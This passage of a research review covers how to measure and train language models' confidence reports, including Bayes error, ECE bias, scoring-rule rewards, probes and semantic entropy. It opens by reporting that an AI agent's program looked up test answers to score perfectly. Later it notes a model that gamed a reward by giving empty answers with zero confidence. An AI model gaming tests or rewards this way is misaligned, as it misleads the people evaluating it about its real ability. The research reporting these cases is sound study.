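The Bayes error also helps expose cheating. When the agent had access to the test answers, one of its credit-risk programs looked them up and got all 500 cases right, although the highest expected accuracy possible without the answers was 97.5%. The program's expected accuracy under the exact probabilities was 96.1%.

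### Calibration measures on trial

With exact probabilities, Dai and colleagues could also test the measures that other researchers use on real text. One of these is multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group on a list, such as each sector of the economy, as well as overall. The version they tested sorts the cases in each group into confidence bins. For each combination of group and bin, it computes

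share of all cases × |mean outcome − mean confidence|

and reports the largest value.

The researchers then treated the exact probabilities as if a model had predicted them. These predictions have a true multicalibration error of zero, but the estimated error was above zero at every sample size in both worlds tested. Outcomes are partly random, so luck produces a gap between predictions and outcomes in almost every combination. The measure ignores the sign of each gap and takes the largest of about 500, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel. The estimates approached the true values as the samples grew, and a predictor that always gave the overall rate still looked clearly worse than a fitted statistical model. The measure can therefore detect large failures, but an estimate above zero is not by itself evidence of poor calibration.

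ECE has the same bias. The ten quiz answers in the first section had an ECE of 0.10. Perfectly calibrated confidences would have produced an average ECE of about 0.15 over many such quizzes, so the quiz gave no evidence of the mild overconfidence it seemed to show. Larger samples reduce the bias slowly. With 25 outputs at a confidence of 0.70, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07 between confidence and accuracy, and reducing it to 0.007 takes 2,500 outputs.

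Calibration measurements on real text also contain this noise, and researchers can estimate its size without knowing the exact probabilities. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, take a model's confidences, draw random outcomes as if each confidence were exactly right, and compute the ECE. They repeat this 200 times and divide the model's actual ECE by the average simulated ECE. A perfectly calibrated model has a ratio of about 1, though chance can push it to about 1.5. Almost every model and question they tested had an ECE above this baseline, often several times above it, so those models were miscalibrated. For multicalibration, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, divide each group's error by the error that chance would typically produce. They report that estimates without this correction are mainly noise.

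Estimates of Bayes error did worse. People use this figure to judge how many of a model's remaining errors are avoidable, but *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) calls it practically impossible to obtain for real datasets because it depends on an unknown distribution. A common approach predicts each outcome from the most similar other cases and converts the resulting error rate into a lower and an upper bound. The conversion assumes enough data that the nearest case is practically identical. With 4,000 cases, both bounds were often above the true Bayes error, especially where the true value was low. Removing the irrelevant details lowered the estimates, but they were still too high. On real text, such an estimate would lead people to underestimate how many errors a better model could avoid.

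Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, had argued that synthetic data can't give transferable insights about these estimators, because they all do well on it. ProbabilityBench undermines that reason, since two of them do badly there. Renggli and colleagues instead take a real dataset and replace a share ρ of its labels at random. With two classes, this raises a Bayes error of R to

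R + ρ(0.5 − R),

so a good estimator's output should rise in step. The method works on real text, but it needs the error rate of the best existing model as an upper limit for R. Dai and colleagues warn that this limit fails if the model has overfitted the test set.

Collecting several labels for each text helps only partly. If an outcome has a probability of 0.5, two independent labels still agree half the time and make the case look certain. In the credit world, a predictor fitted to pairs of labels had an error of 0.017 against the distribution of such pairs, but 0.144 against the distribution of exact probabilities. More labels per memo narrowed the gap.

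### Rankings on real cases

Dai and colleagues did not compare their ranking of models with a ranking on real manuscripts or companies, and by early December 2026 nobody else appears to have done so. The comparison does not require exact probabilities, because the loss formula from the bijection task implies that models' average losses on the same real cases differ only by the difference in their KL divergence. With enough cases, ranking models by average loss therefore gives the same order as ranking them by KL divergence. Sharma and colleagues propose a similar extension of their own benchmark, adding real texts with human labels to the generated ones.

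Results on related benchmarks give reason for caution. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and several language models on 36 public datasets and on small tasks with four options and exact probabilities. The table compares Jev with the language models that reasoned step by step before answering. Its last two columns give the average error, in percentage points, in the probability of the most likely option.

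| Model | ECE on public datasets | Error without a clue | Error after a clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.053 | 53.75 | 28.12 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.078 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.101 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.145 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.172 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

Jev has the best calibration on the public datasets but by far the largest errors on the exact tasks. This is partly because the exact tasks provided all the numbers needed to calculate the answer, which favors models that can do the arithmetic, while ProbabilityBench does not provide them.

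The answer format also affects Jev's error. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, gave Jev 365 items with exact probabilities. Its average error was 0.08 when it answered yes or no and 0.24 when it chose between "True" and "False" as listed options. ProbabilityBench used the yes-or-no format and Duan and colleagues used listed options, which may partly explain why Jev did better on the memos. On real data, listed options may work better. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, found that Jev's probabilities for listed options were well calibrated on public datasets, while its yes-or-no probabilities needed adjusted thresholds. In a small set of prompts, some of which tried to hijack a model, its yes-or-no scores had an AUROC of 0.982, but a threshold of 0.5 missed half of the attacks.

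*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) compared how 30 models ranked at forecasting events in a computer strategy game with how they ranked on real-world forecasting questions. The rank correlation was 0.43, which means that roughly one pair of models in three changes order between the two benchmarks. The game scores had a slightly stronger correlation, 0.48, with a general index of AI capability, so much of the agreement may reflect that stronger models forecast better on both benchmarks. A lender choosing a model for real credit memos would still have to test the candidates on past loans.

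## Confidence reports trained on arithmetic and trivia

The models in ProbabilityBench judged events described in a memo. Developers can also train a model to report the chance that its own answer is right, using questions whose answers they can check. Two experiments from 2022 started this line of work, and both tested whether the skill carries over to other subjects.

### GPT-3 on addition and subtraction

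*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) studied GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The paper introduced CalibratedMath, a suite of 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, each split into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format.

Lin and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers to 100 random questions for each sub-task in addition and subtraction, and labelled every answer with the share that were right. If 30 were right, all 100 answers, right or wrong, got the label "30%". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued its training) on about 10,000 of these labelled answers. The training target was therefore GPT-3's accuracy on each type of sum. They accept that this makes some labels poor. The same method might give "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

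They tested the model on two other sets of problems. One covered multiplication and division and was slightly harder than the training set. The other had questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and was much easier, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% on the training set. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and a calibration error much like ECE. Both are percentages, and lower is better.

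| Source of the confidence | Several answers: MSE | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: MSE | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the fine-tuned model | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| The same number every time | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

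Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalizes reasonably well to both sets. That is fair for the questions with several answers, where it did better than everything else, although the model was underconfident because the questions were easier than those in training. Stated confidence can also fall because a question has several right answers, as the next section describes. The conclusion is too strong for multiplication and division, where the stated confidences were worse calibrated than a constant and did worse than the untrained token probabilities on both measures.

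A rough calculation from the table shows that GPT-3's stated confidences were better at ranking its answers than at giving the probability that each was right. A forecaster who knew only GPT-3's exact accuracy on multiplication and division would have an MSE of about 14.6. The stated confidences had an MSE of 15.5, but miscalibration accounts for at least 0.19², or 3.6 points, of that. The remainder is at most about 11.9, which is below 14.6, so the confidences carried some information about which answers were right.

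### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that it would answer correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". They added an output to a model with 52 billion parameters and fine-tuned the whole model on trivia. For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The target was the model's success rate on each question, which is more specific than the target used for GPT-3, its success rate on a type of sum.

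The table compares this version with one that also trained on arithmetic, story completion and Python functions. Neither version trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Brier score is another name for the MSE, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
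| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The model trained only on trivia ordered arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the model trained on arithmetic. The confidence it reported on new tasks was mostly too low. On story completion it reported low confidence for nearly every question, and always answering 50% would have given a better Brier score (0.25). Training on four tasks improved the model's ordering and Brier score on GSM8K, but changed it from underconfident to overconfident on that task.

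P(IK) responds to relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. It's less clear how much P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows. The researchers trained two models of equal size on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On questions that only model A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. The model that answered correctly had the higher average in both cases, but the differences were small, which suggests that P(IK) mostly tracks how hard a question is for language models in general. It also gives every answer to a question the same score, like the difficulty scorer that Xia and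 colleagues simulated.

### Targets from repeated sampling

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) later refined the training target in *Uncertainty Distillation*. They sampled 100 answers to each question and counted how often each answer came up. They used questions with known answers to convert these frequencies into probabilities of being right. They then fine-tuned the model to add a phrase to its answer, ranging from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".

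Before fine-tuning, the confidence phrases Llama-3.2-3B used had little relation to whether its answers were right. On questions about social situations, 68% of its answers in the lowest confidence group were right, compared with 65% in the highest. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.545 to 0.784 on these questions and from 0.548 to 0.743 on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. A method that grouped 20 sampled answers by meaning reached 0.601 and 0.646. But Hager and colleagues trained and tested on the same datasets and left other tasks to future work, so we don't know how much performance would drop on other tasks, if at all.

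In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on trivia, school mathematics and academic multiple-choice questions. On new questions of the same kinds, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 and its AUROC rose by 0.17. They also tested the models on medical questions, legal questions and common misconceptions, where both improved less.

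Models trained to state their confidence as a number did not reliably get better at picking which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training on such comparisons did not reliably improve the numerical reports. If fine-tuning had given the models a better general estimate of their own reliability, both skills should have improved. It seems instead to have mainly taught them one way to report confidence, though training on both kinds of report together gave broader gains.

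### What a scoring rule rewards

Lin and colleagues had called their own training method less principled than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. A scoring rule grades a confidence against the result, and it is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected grade. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the model receives

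reward = c − (q − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², so the model also gets more reward by choosing answers that are more likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules would break this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly reported confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. When Damani and colleagues dropped the reward for correctness, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its ECE and accuracy were both 0.00.

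The reward guarantees honest confidence reports only on the questions for which it is computed. Suppose that in training, the model is right 80% of the time when it finds two passages that support its answer. Its average penalty is 0.16 if it reports 0.80, 0.18 if it reports 0.95 and 0.25 if it reports 0.50, so training pushes it towards 0.80. Suppose the model is then used on legal questions, where answers with two supporting passages are right only 40% of the time, and it still reports 0.80. The average penalty would be 0.40, compared with 0.24 for an honest report of 0.40, but training has ended, so the penalty no longer affects what the model reports.

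Adding legal questions to the training data helps only if the model can distinguish them from the other questions. If it can't, and legal questions make up a tenth of the data, the best single confidence it can report is 0.76, which is calibrated on the mixture but far too high for the legal questions.

### Confidence that moves less than accuracy

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several passages. They removed some of the needed passages before training, then tested the model on the standard version of HotpotQA and six other datasets.

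| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |

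Averaged over the six new datasets, the ECE was 0.21, seven times as high as on HotpotQA, while the AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.68. Both were still much better than with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, which gave an ECE of 0.46 and an AUROC of 0.50 on the same six datasets.

Calibration carried over best to trivia, where the model was about as accurate as on HotpotQA, and worst to SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy differed most from that on HotpotQA. The ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA, where only 12% of answers were right, must come mostly from overconfidence, while the ECE of 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where 91% were right, must come mostly from underconfidence. Lowering every confidence would therefore improve calibration on SimpleQA but worsen it on CommonsenseQA.

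The ranking of methods did not always hold on other kinds of question. When Damani and colleagues trained confidence reports on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, the reports had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics, but an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60 on five other kinds of question. On SimpleQA the AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance. A separate classifier, trained to judge the answers of a model that had learned from correctness alone, had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics but 0.55 elsewhere, so choosing between the two methods by their mathematics results would have selected the one that did worse on the other questions.

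Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that confidence also changed much less than accuracy within mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B with the reward that Damani and colleagues had used. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. During training, the ECE improved but the AUROC did not.

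Their explanation starts with the models as they were before this training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If the model gives the confidence value i with probability πᵢ, the push that training applies to that value is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J),

where uᵢ is the average reward for giving that value and J is the average over all values. A value that the model gives once in a thousand answers gets a tiny push, however well it would have scored.

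Wang and colleagues therefore added a round of fine-tuning first, with confidence targets spread evenly over the scale. Each target is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the score for the individual answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At a success rate of 60%, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. This reduced calibration errors and improved the ordering of answers by confidence for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model on mathematics to state its confidence before and after reasoning. This also improved calibration on GPQA and TriviaQA, though clear gaps remained.

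### Probes trained on a damaged copy

All these methods need questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, and such questions are becoming scarce for strong models. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions. Scale AI ranks models by their accuracy on it and also computes a calibration error from their stated confidence. The best accuracy rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of the exam's release, according to *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026).

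Hager, Zeng and Andrews tried to train a probe to detect a model's mistakes without using hard questions. They took a model that answers easy questions almost perfectly and damaged a copy of it, either by adding random noise to its attention layers (dropout) or by training it to forget the answers (unlearning). The copy made mistakes on the easy questions, and they trained the probe to recognise these from the copy's activations. They then tested the probe on the undamaged model's answers to hard questions. This tests a probe rather than stated confidence, but the problem of transfer is the same.

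The training questions covered school science and common sense. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with probes that read the activations after the answer. ARC-Easy is another set of school science questions, and the other two are much harder.

| Test set | Accuracy | Ordinary probe: ECE | AUROC | Dropout probe: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.9% | 0.054 | 0.824 | 0.199 | 0.791 |
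| MMLU-Pro (science subjects) | 36.6% | 0.455 | 0.741 | 0.100 | 0.708 |
| GPQA | 24.7% | 0.551 | 0.685 | 0.179 | 0.624 |

The ordinary probe's ECE was ten times as high on GPQA as on ARC-Easy. Dropout lowered the ECE in 11 of 12 comparisons across three models, two hard test sets and two probe positions, but it also lowered the AUROC in 6. On ARC-Easy, it raised the ECE in 5 of 6 comparisons. The models were right more than 90% of the time on that test, so the larger calibration errors must come mainly from underconfidence. Much of the gain on hard questions may therefore come from lowering confidence generally, which helps only when the model is often wrong. Hager and colleagues liken the method to recalibration without calibration data.

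They also trained probes on ambiguous or unanswerable questions, where the uncertainty is aleatoric. Those probes did not help recognise missing knowledge on hard questions.

### What a model means by "very likely"

In ordinary text a reader rarely sees a number or a probe score, only phrases such as "I think" or "almost certainly". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared what such phrases convey to people with how reliable they are in a model's answers. From earlier psychological studies they compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases. They then asked models to use such phrases and fitted a value to each one, so that the values best predicted which answers were right. Some of the results for GPT-4o on school science questions were:

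| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

GPT-4o's answers were more reliable when it said "I think" than when it said "almost certain", although a reader would trust "almost certain" more. All eleven values that Duan and colleagues list for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31, which suggests that they are evenly spaced ranks rather than frequencies. If so, the value of 0.355 for "very likely" means that the phrase ranked about a third of the way up from the least to the most reliable, not that answers containing it were right 35.5% of the time.

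The mismatch still has practical effects. When Duan and colleagues used the human values to score GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.41, so answers that sounded surer were more often wrong. Using values fitted to GPT-4o raised the AUROC to about 0.6. On the science questions, values fitted to one model also worked fairly well for others, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.72. But the researchers fitted the values using 300 questions from each dataset they tested on, so these results do not show whether a phrase keeps its value on a new kind of question.

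Two other studies suggest that the confidence behind a phrase often changes with the data. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that it was fairly stable on similar data but less so on different data. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compared phrases with the models' internal confidence and found that the level behind each phrase shifted with the data and the difficulty of the task, though the ranking of the phrases partly held. The levels were more stable in larger models, but the differences in confidence between phrases were no clearer.

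## Semantic entropy on questions with several right answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers to a question differ in meaning. It is the best-known score based on agreement among samples, and it doesn't depend on the model's own report of its confidence. It works well on trivia, where each question has one right answer. But many ordinary questions have several, and a model that knows them all will vary its answers, which raises its semantic entropy as guessing would.

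### From ten replies to one number

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. The model outputs "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once, "Sydney" twice, "It's Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once. These ten outputs contain six distinct strings, and the entropy over those strings is 1.70 nats.

The next step is to group the replies by meaning. A second model compares them in pairs, and two replies go in the same group if each implies the other. "In April 1912" and "in 1912" would stay apart, because the first implies the second but not the reverse. The replies about Australia form three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

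−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats.

The other 0.80 nats came only from differences in wording. If all ten replies had named Canberra, in whatever words, the semantic entropy would be zero. Some versions of semantic entropy weight each reply by its token probabilities instead of counting replies.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 and tested it on short answers to trivia and reading-comprehension questions. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues extended it to biographies. They split each biography into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of newly generated answers to those questions. They aimed to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both incorrect and arbitrary. This excludes false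 answers that the model repeats every time, which Chen and colleagues call confident hallucinations.

The medical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level confidence in both question answering and long text, and describes it as ready for use as a safety gate in clinical work. But some medical questions have one right answer and others have several. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *The Illusion of Certainty*. The only right answer to which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack is insulin, but metformin, a sulfonylurea or a DPP-4 inhibitor could each be a reasonable answer to which medicine to take for type 2 diabetes.

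### Why entropy works when one answer is right

Tomov and colleagues write p for the model's distribution over meanings and p* for the true distribution of answers. As in the loss formula for the bijection task, the total uncertainty is

H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. If only one answer, y*, is right, p* gives it a probability of 1. The first term is then zero and the second becomes

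KL(p*‖p) = −ln p(y*).

In the Australian example, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, so its epistemic uncertainty is 0.51 nats. If the probability were 0.1, the uncertainty would be 2.30 nats.

High entropy now guarantees some epistemic uncertainty. If a model spreads its replies so widely that no answer has a probability above 0.5, the right answer doesn't either, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.69 nats.

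The guarantee for low entropy is weaker, because a model can be confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.95 on 60% of questions. Whenever that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.05, so the loss is at least 3.0 nats. If the average loss over all questions is 0.3 nats, the model can make such errors on at most a tenth of all questions, or a sixth of the confident ones. If the average loss is 1 nat, more than half of the confident answers could be wrong. So a good result on trivia that a model knows well gives little assurance about a subject it knows badly, even if every question in that subject has one right answer.

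### Two truths behind the same replies

When several answers can be right, entropy no longer has these guarantees. Suppose a model answers A half the time and B half the time, so p = (0.5, 0.5). If both answers are right and equally common, the true distribution is also (0.5, 0.5) and the divergence is 0. If only A is right, the true distribution is (1, 0) and the divergence is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. Since p is the same in both cases, any score computed from it is also the same.

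Tomov and colleagues prove this in general. For any distribution a model gives over K answers, one possible true distribution matches it exactly and another is at least ln K away. Therefore, no function of the model's answer distribution can identify its epistemic uncertainty.

The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. If a user knows that nearly all the questions have one right answer, high entropy is still a good sign that the model doesn't know the answer. The proof also covers only scores computed from the answer distribution, so it doesn't rule out methods that read a model's activations or check how its answers change when the prompt changes.

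Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, have a similar problem. Their usual uncertainty score, mutual information, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose three models are each certain of a different answer. Their mutual information is ln 3 (1.10 nats), the highest possible value for three models. If only one answer is right, at least two of the models are wrong. But if all three answers are right and equally common, the averaged prediction is perfect, even though the score is the same.

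### Counting answers in Wikipedia

Testing this requires the true distribution p*, which ordinary question sets don't provide. Tomov and colleagues estimated it for questions from two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and called the results MAQA* and AmbigQA*. They rewrote each question to request a single answer, for example "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" Then they searched Wikipedia for passages containing a keyword from the question and one of the right answers, and used a language model to check whether each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle question, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, and converted these counts into probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

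MAQA* has 468 questions and AmbigQA* has 2,553. The researchers measured concordance, the probability that the question with the higher score in a pair also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. Like AUROC, it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ordering. The table shows results for Gemma 3-12B, but the ensemble also includes a Llama and a Qwen model.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
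|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the likeliest reply | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

On MAQA*, semantic entropy and the ensemble were close to chance. They did better on AmbigQA*, largely because nearly all the Wikipedia passages support one answer for many of its questions. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), who introduced the original MAQA dataset, had seen a similar difference. When they moved from single answers to several, AUROC fell much more on MAQA than on AmbigQA. They attribute this to most AmbigQA questions requiring a single answer.

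The evidence against probes is weaker. These probes predict epistemic uncertainty before the model answers, and on MAQA* each was trained on only about 312 questions. On the easier task of separating high from low epistemic uncertainty, the neural-network probe for Gemma had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.69 on each of the other sets, all well above chance.

Semantic entropy worked better on trivia as model size increased, but worse on questions with several right answers. From the 1-billion- to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, its concordance rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. The researchers' explanation is that a small model often knows none of the right answers and guesses widely, so its high entropy reflects ignorance. A developer who tested only on trivia would have concluded that the method improves with model size.

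### What the counts measure

The results depend on whether Wikipedia counts are a sensible standard. Tomov and colleagues argue that a model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in its training text. They use Wikipedia as a substitute because developers keep that text secret. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions, and the concordance of semantic entropy for Gemma 3-12B stayed between 0.53 and 0.55 on MAQA* and between 0.60 and 0.66 on AmbigQA*. Allowing for error in the small counts made the results slightly worse.

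These checks show that people mention the answers at similar rates in different collections, but not that a good model should answer at those rates. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution even with unlimited data. Wikipedia has 188 passages for "Elsa" and 91 for "Anna" as princesses in the film *Frozen*. To match those rates, a model asked to name one would have to say "Elsa" about two-thirds of the time and "Anna" the rest, even though always saying "Anna" would be correct.

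In the fire triangle example, the right answers are heat, fuel and oxygen. To avoid infinite divergences, the researchers give a probability of 0.01 to any right answer that never appears among a model's replies. A model that always says "oxygen" then has an epistemic uncertainty of about 2.2 nats, although every reply is right. A model that always says "carbon", which is wrong, has about 3.5 nats. Both have a semantic entropy of zero. A model that divides its replies evenly among the three right answers has the highest entropy of the three models, although its epistemic uncertainty is the lowest, at almost zero. This mismatch probably helps explain why several methods did worse than chance on the most ambiguous questions.

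Models often give the same valid answer every time they are asked a question. The instruction-tuned models in the study (those trained further to follow requests) had zero entropy on most questions, including those with several right answers.

### The same question in three versions

Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured correctness instead. They used GPT-5 to draft three versions of each MAQA question. One has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one omits a detail needed to answer it, such as asking which football club first won "all three of those tournaments" without naming the three European cups. People checked each question and edited or rejected the bad ones, which left 539 complete triplets.

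GPT-5 also judged the answers, and it agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of a sample from each version. On questions with several right answers, any valid answer counted as correct. On questions with a missing detail, the model had to ask for clarification, and any definite answer counted as wrong.

The main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It rejects the most uncertain answers first and tracks the accuracy of the rest:

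PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection).

Each area lies under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected, up to 75%. The PRR is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection.

Suppose two of four answers are right. With a perfect score, the two wrong answers are rejected first, so the accuracy of the remaining answers is 0.50, 0.67, 1 and 1 after zero, one, two and three rejections, an average of 0.792. A second score ranks the answers for rejection in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. Its accuracies are 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1, an average of 0.667. Random rejection averages 0.5. Using these averages in place of the areas, the second score's PRR is (0.667 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5), or 0.57. Its AUROC is 0.75.

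Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 methods on five models. Averaged over the models, the PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on single-answer questions to 0.429 on those with several right answers, and the PRR of stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. Both losses are substantial, but both averages are still well above zero. The results for individual models vary much more.

| Model | Semantic entropy, one answer | Several answers | Stated confidence, one answer | Several answers |
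|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.572 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.764 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.855 | 0.295 |

Semantic entropy hardly changed for the smallest Llama and Qwen. For Llama-3.3-70B it lost two-thirds of its value, and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.519, close to chance. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have learned only one valid answer and repeat it, while larger ones have learned several and switch between them. This fits the results for the different sizes of Gemma. The GPT-4.1 figures are less certain because it made only 28 errors on single-answer questions and 44 on those with several answers.

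The researchers attribute the loss to false alarms. If N answers are equally good, a well-informed model gives each a probability of 1/N, so any of them scores ln N, the same as if the model were guessing among N candidates. Uncertainty scores for correct answers rose in every family of methods, including stated confidence. The same effect may have contributed to GPT-3's underconfidence on arithmetic questions with several right answers.

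The ranking of methods changed too. Semantic density, which measures how much probability the model gives to answers close in meaning to its main answer, ranked first of the 16 methods on single-answer questions but 11th on questions with several answers. Stated confidence fell from second place to last. Semantic entropy rose from sixth to first, mainly because its performance dropped less than that of the others.

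Questions with a missing detail had the opposite effect. Models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of these questions. They usually settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so uncertainty scores were lower for these answers than for wrong answers to clear questions. Semantic entropy had an average PRR of 0.444 on a mixture of clear single-answer questions and questions with a missing detail.

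The methods had similar problems on newer models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 don't provide token probabilities, so Goloburda and colleagues tested only five methods on them. When questions had several right answers, the PRR of stated confidence fell from 0.625 to 0.475 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.209 for GPT-5.6. The simplest relative of semantic entropy counts the groups of answers that share a meaning. Its PRR fell from 0.340 to −0.029 for GPT-5.6, slightly worse than random rejection.

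### Two standards for the same models

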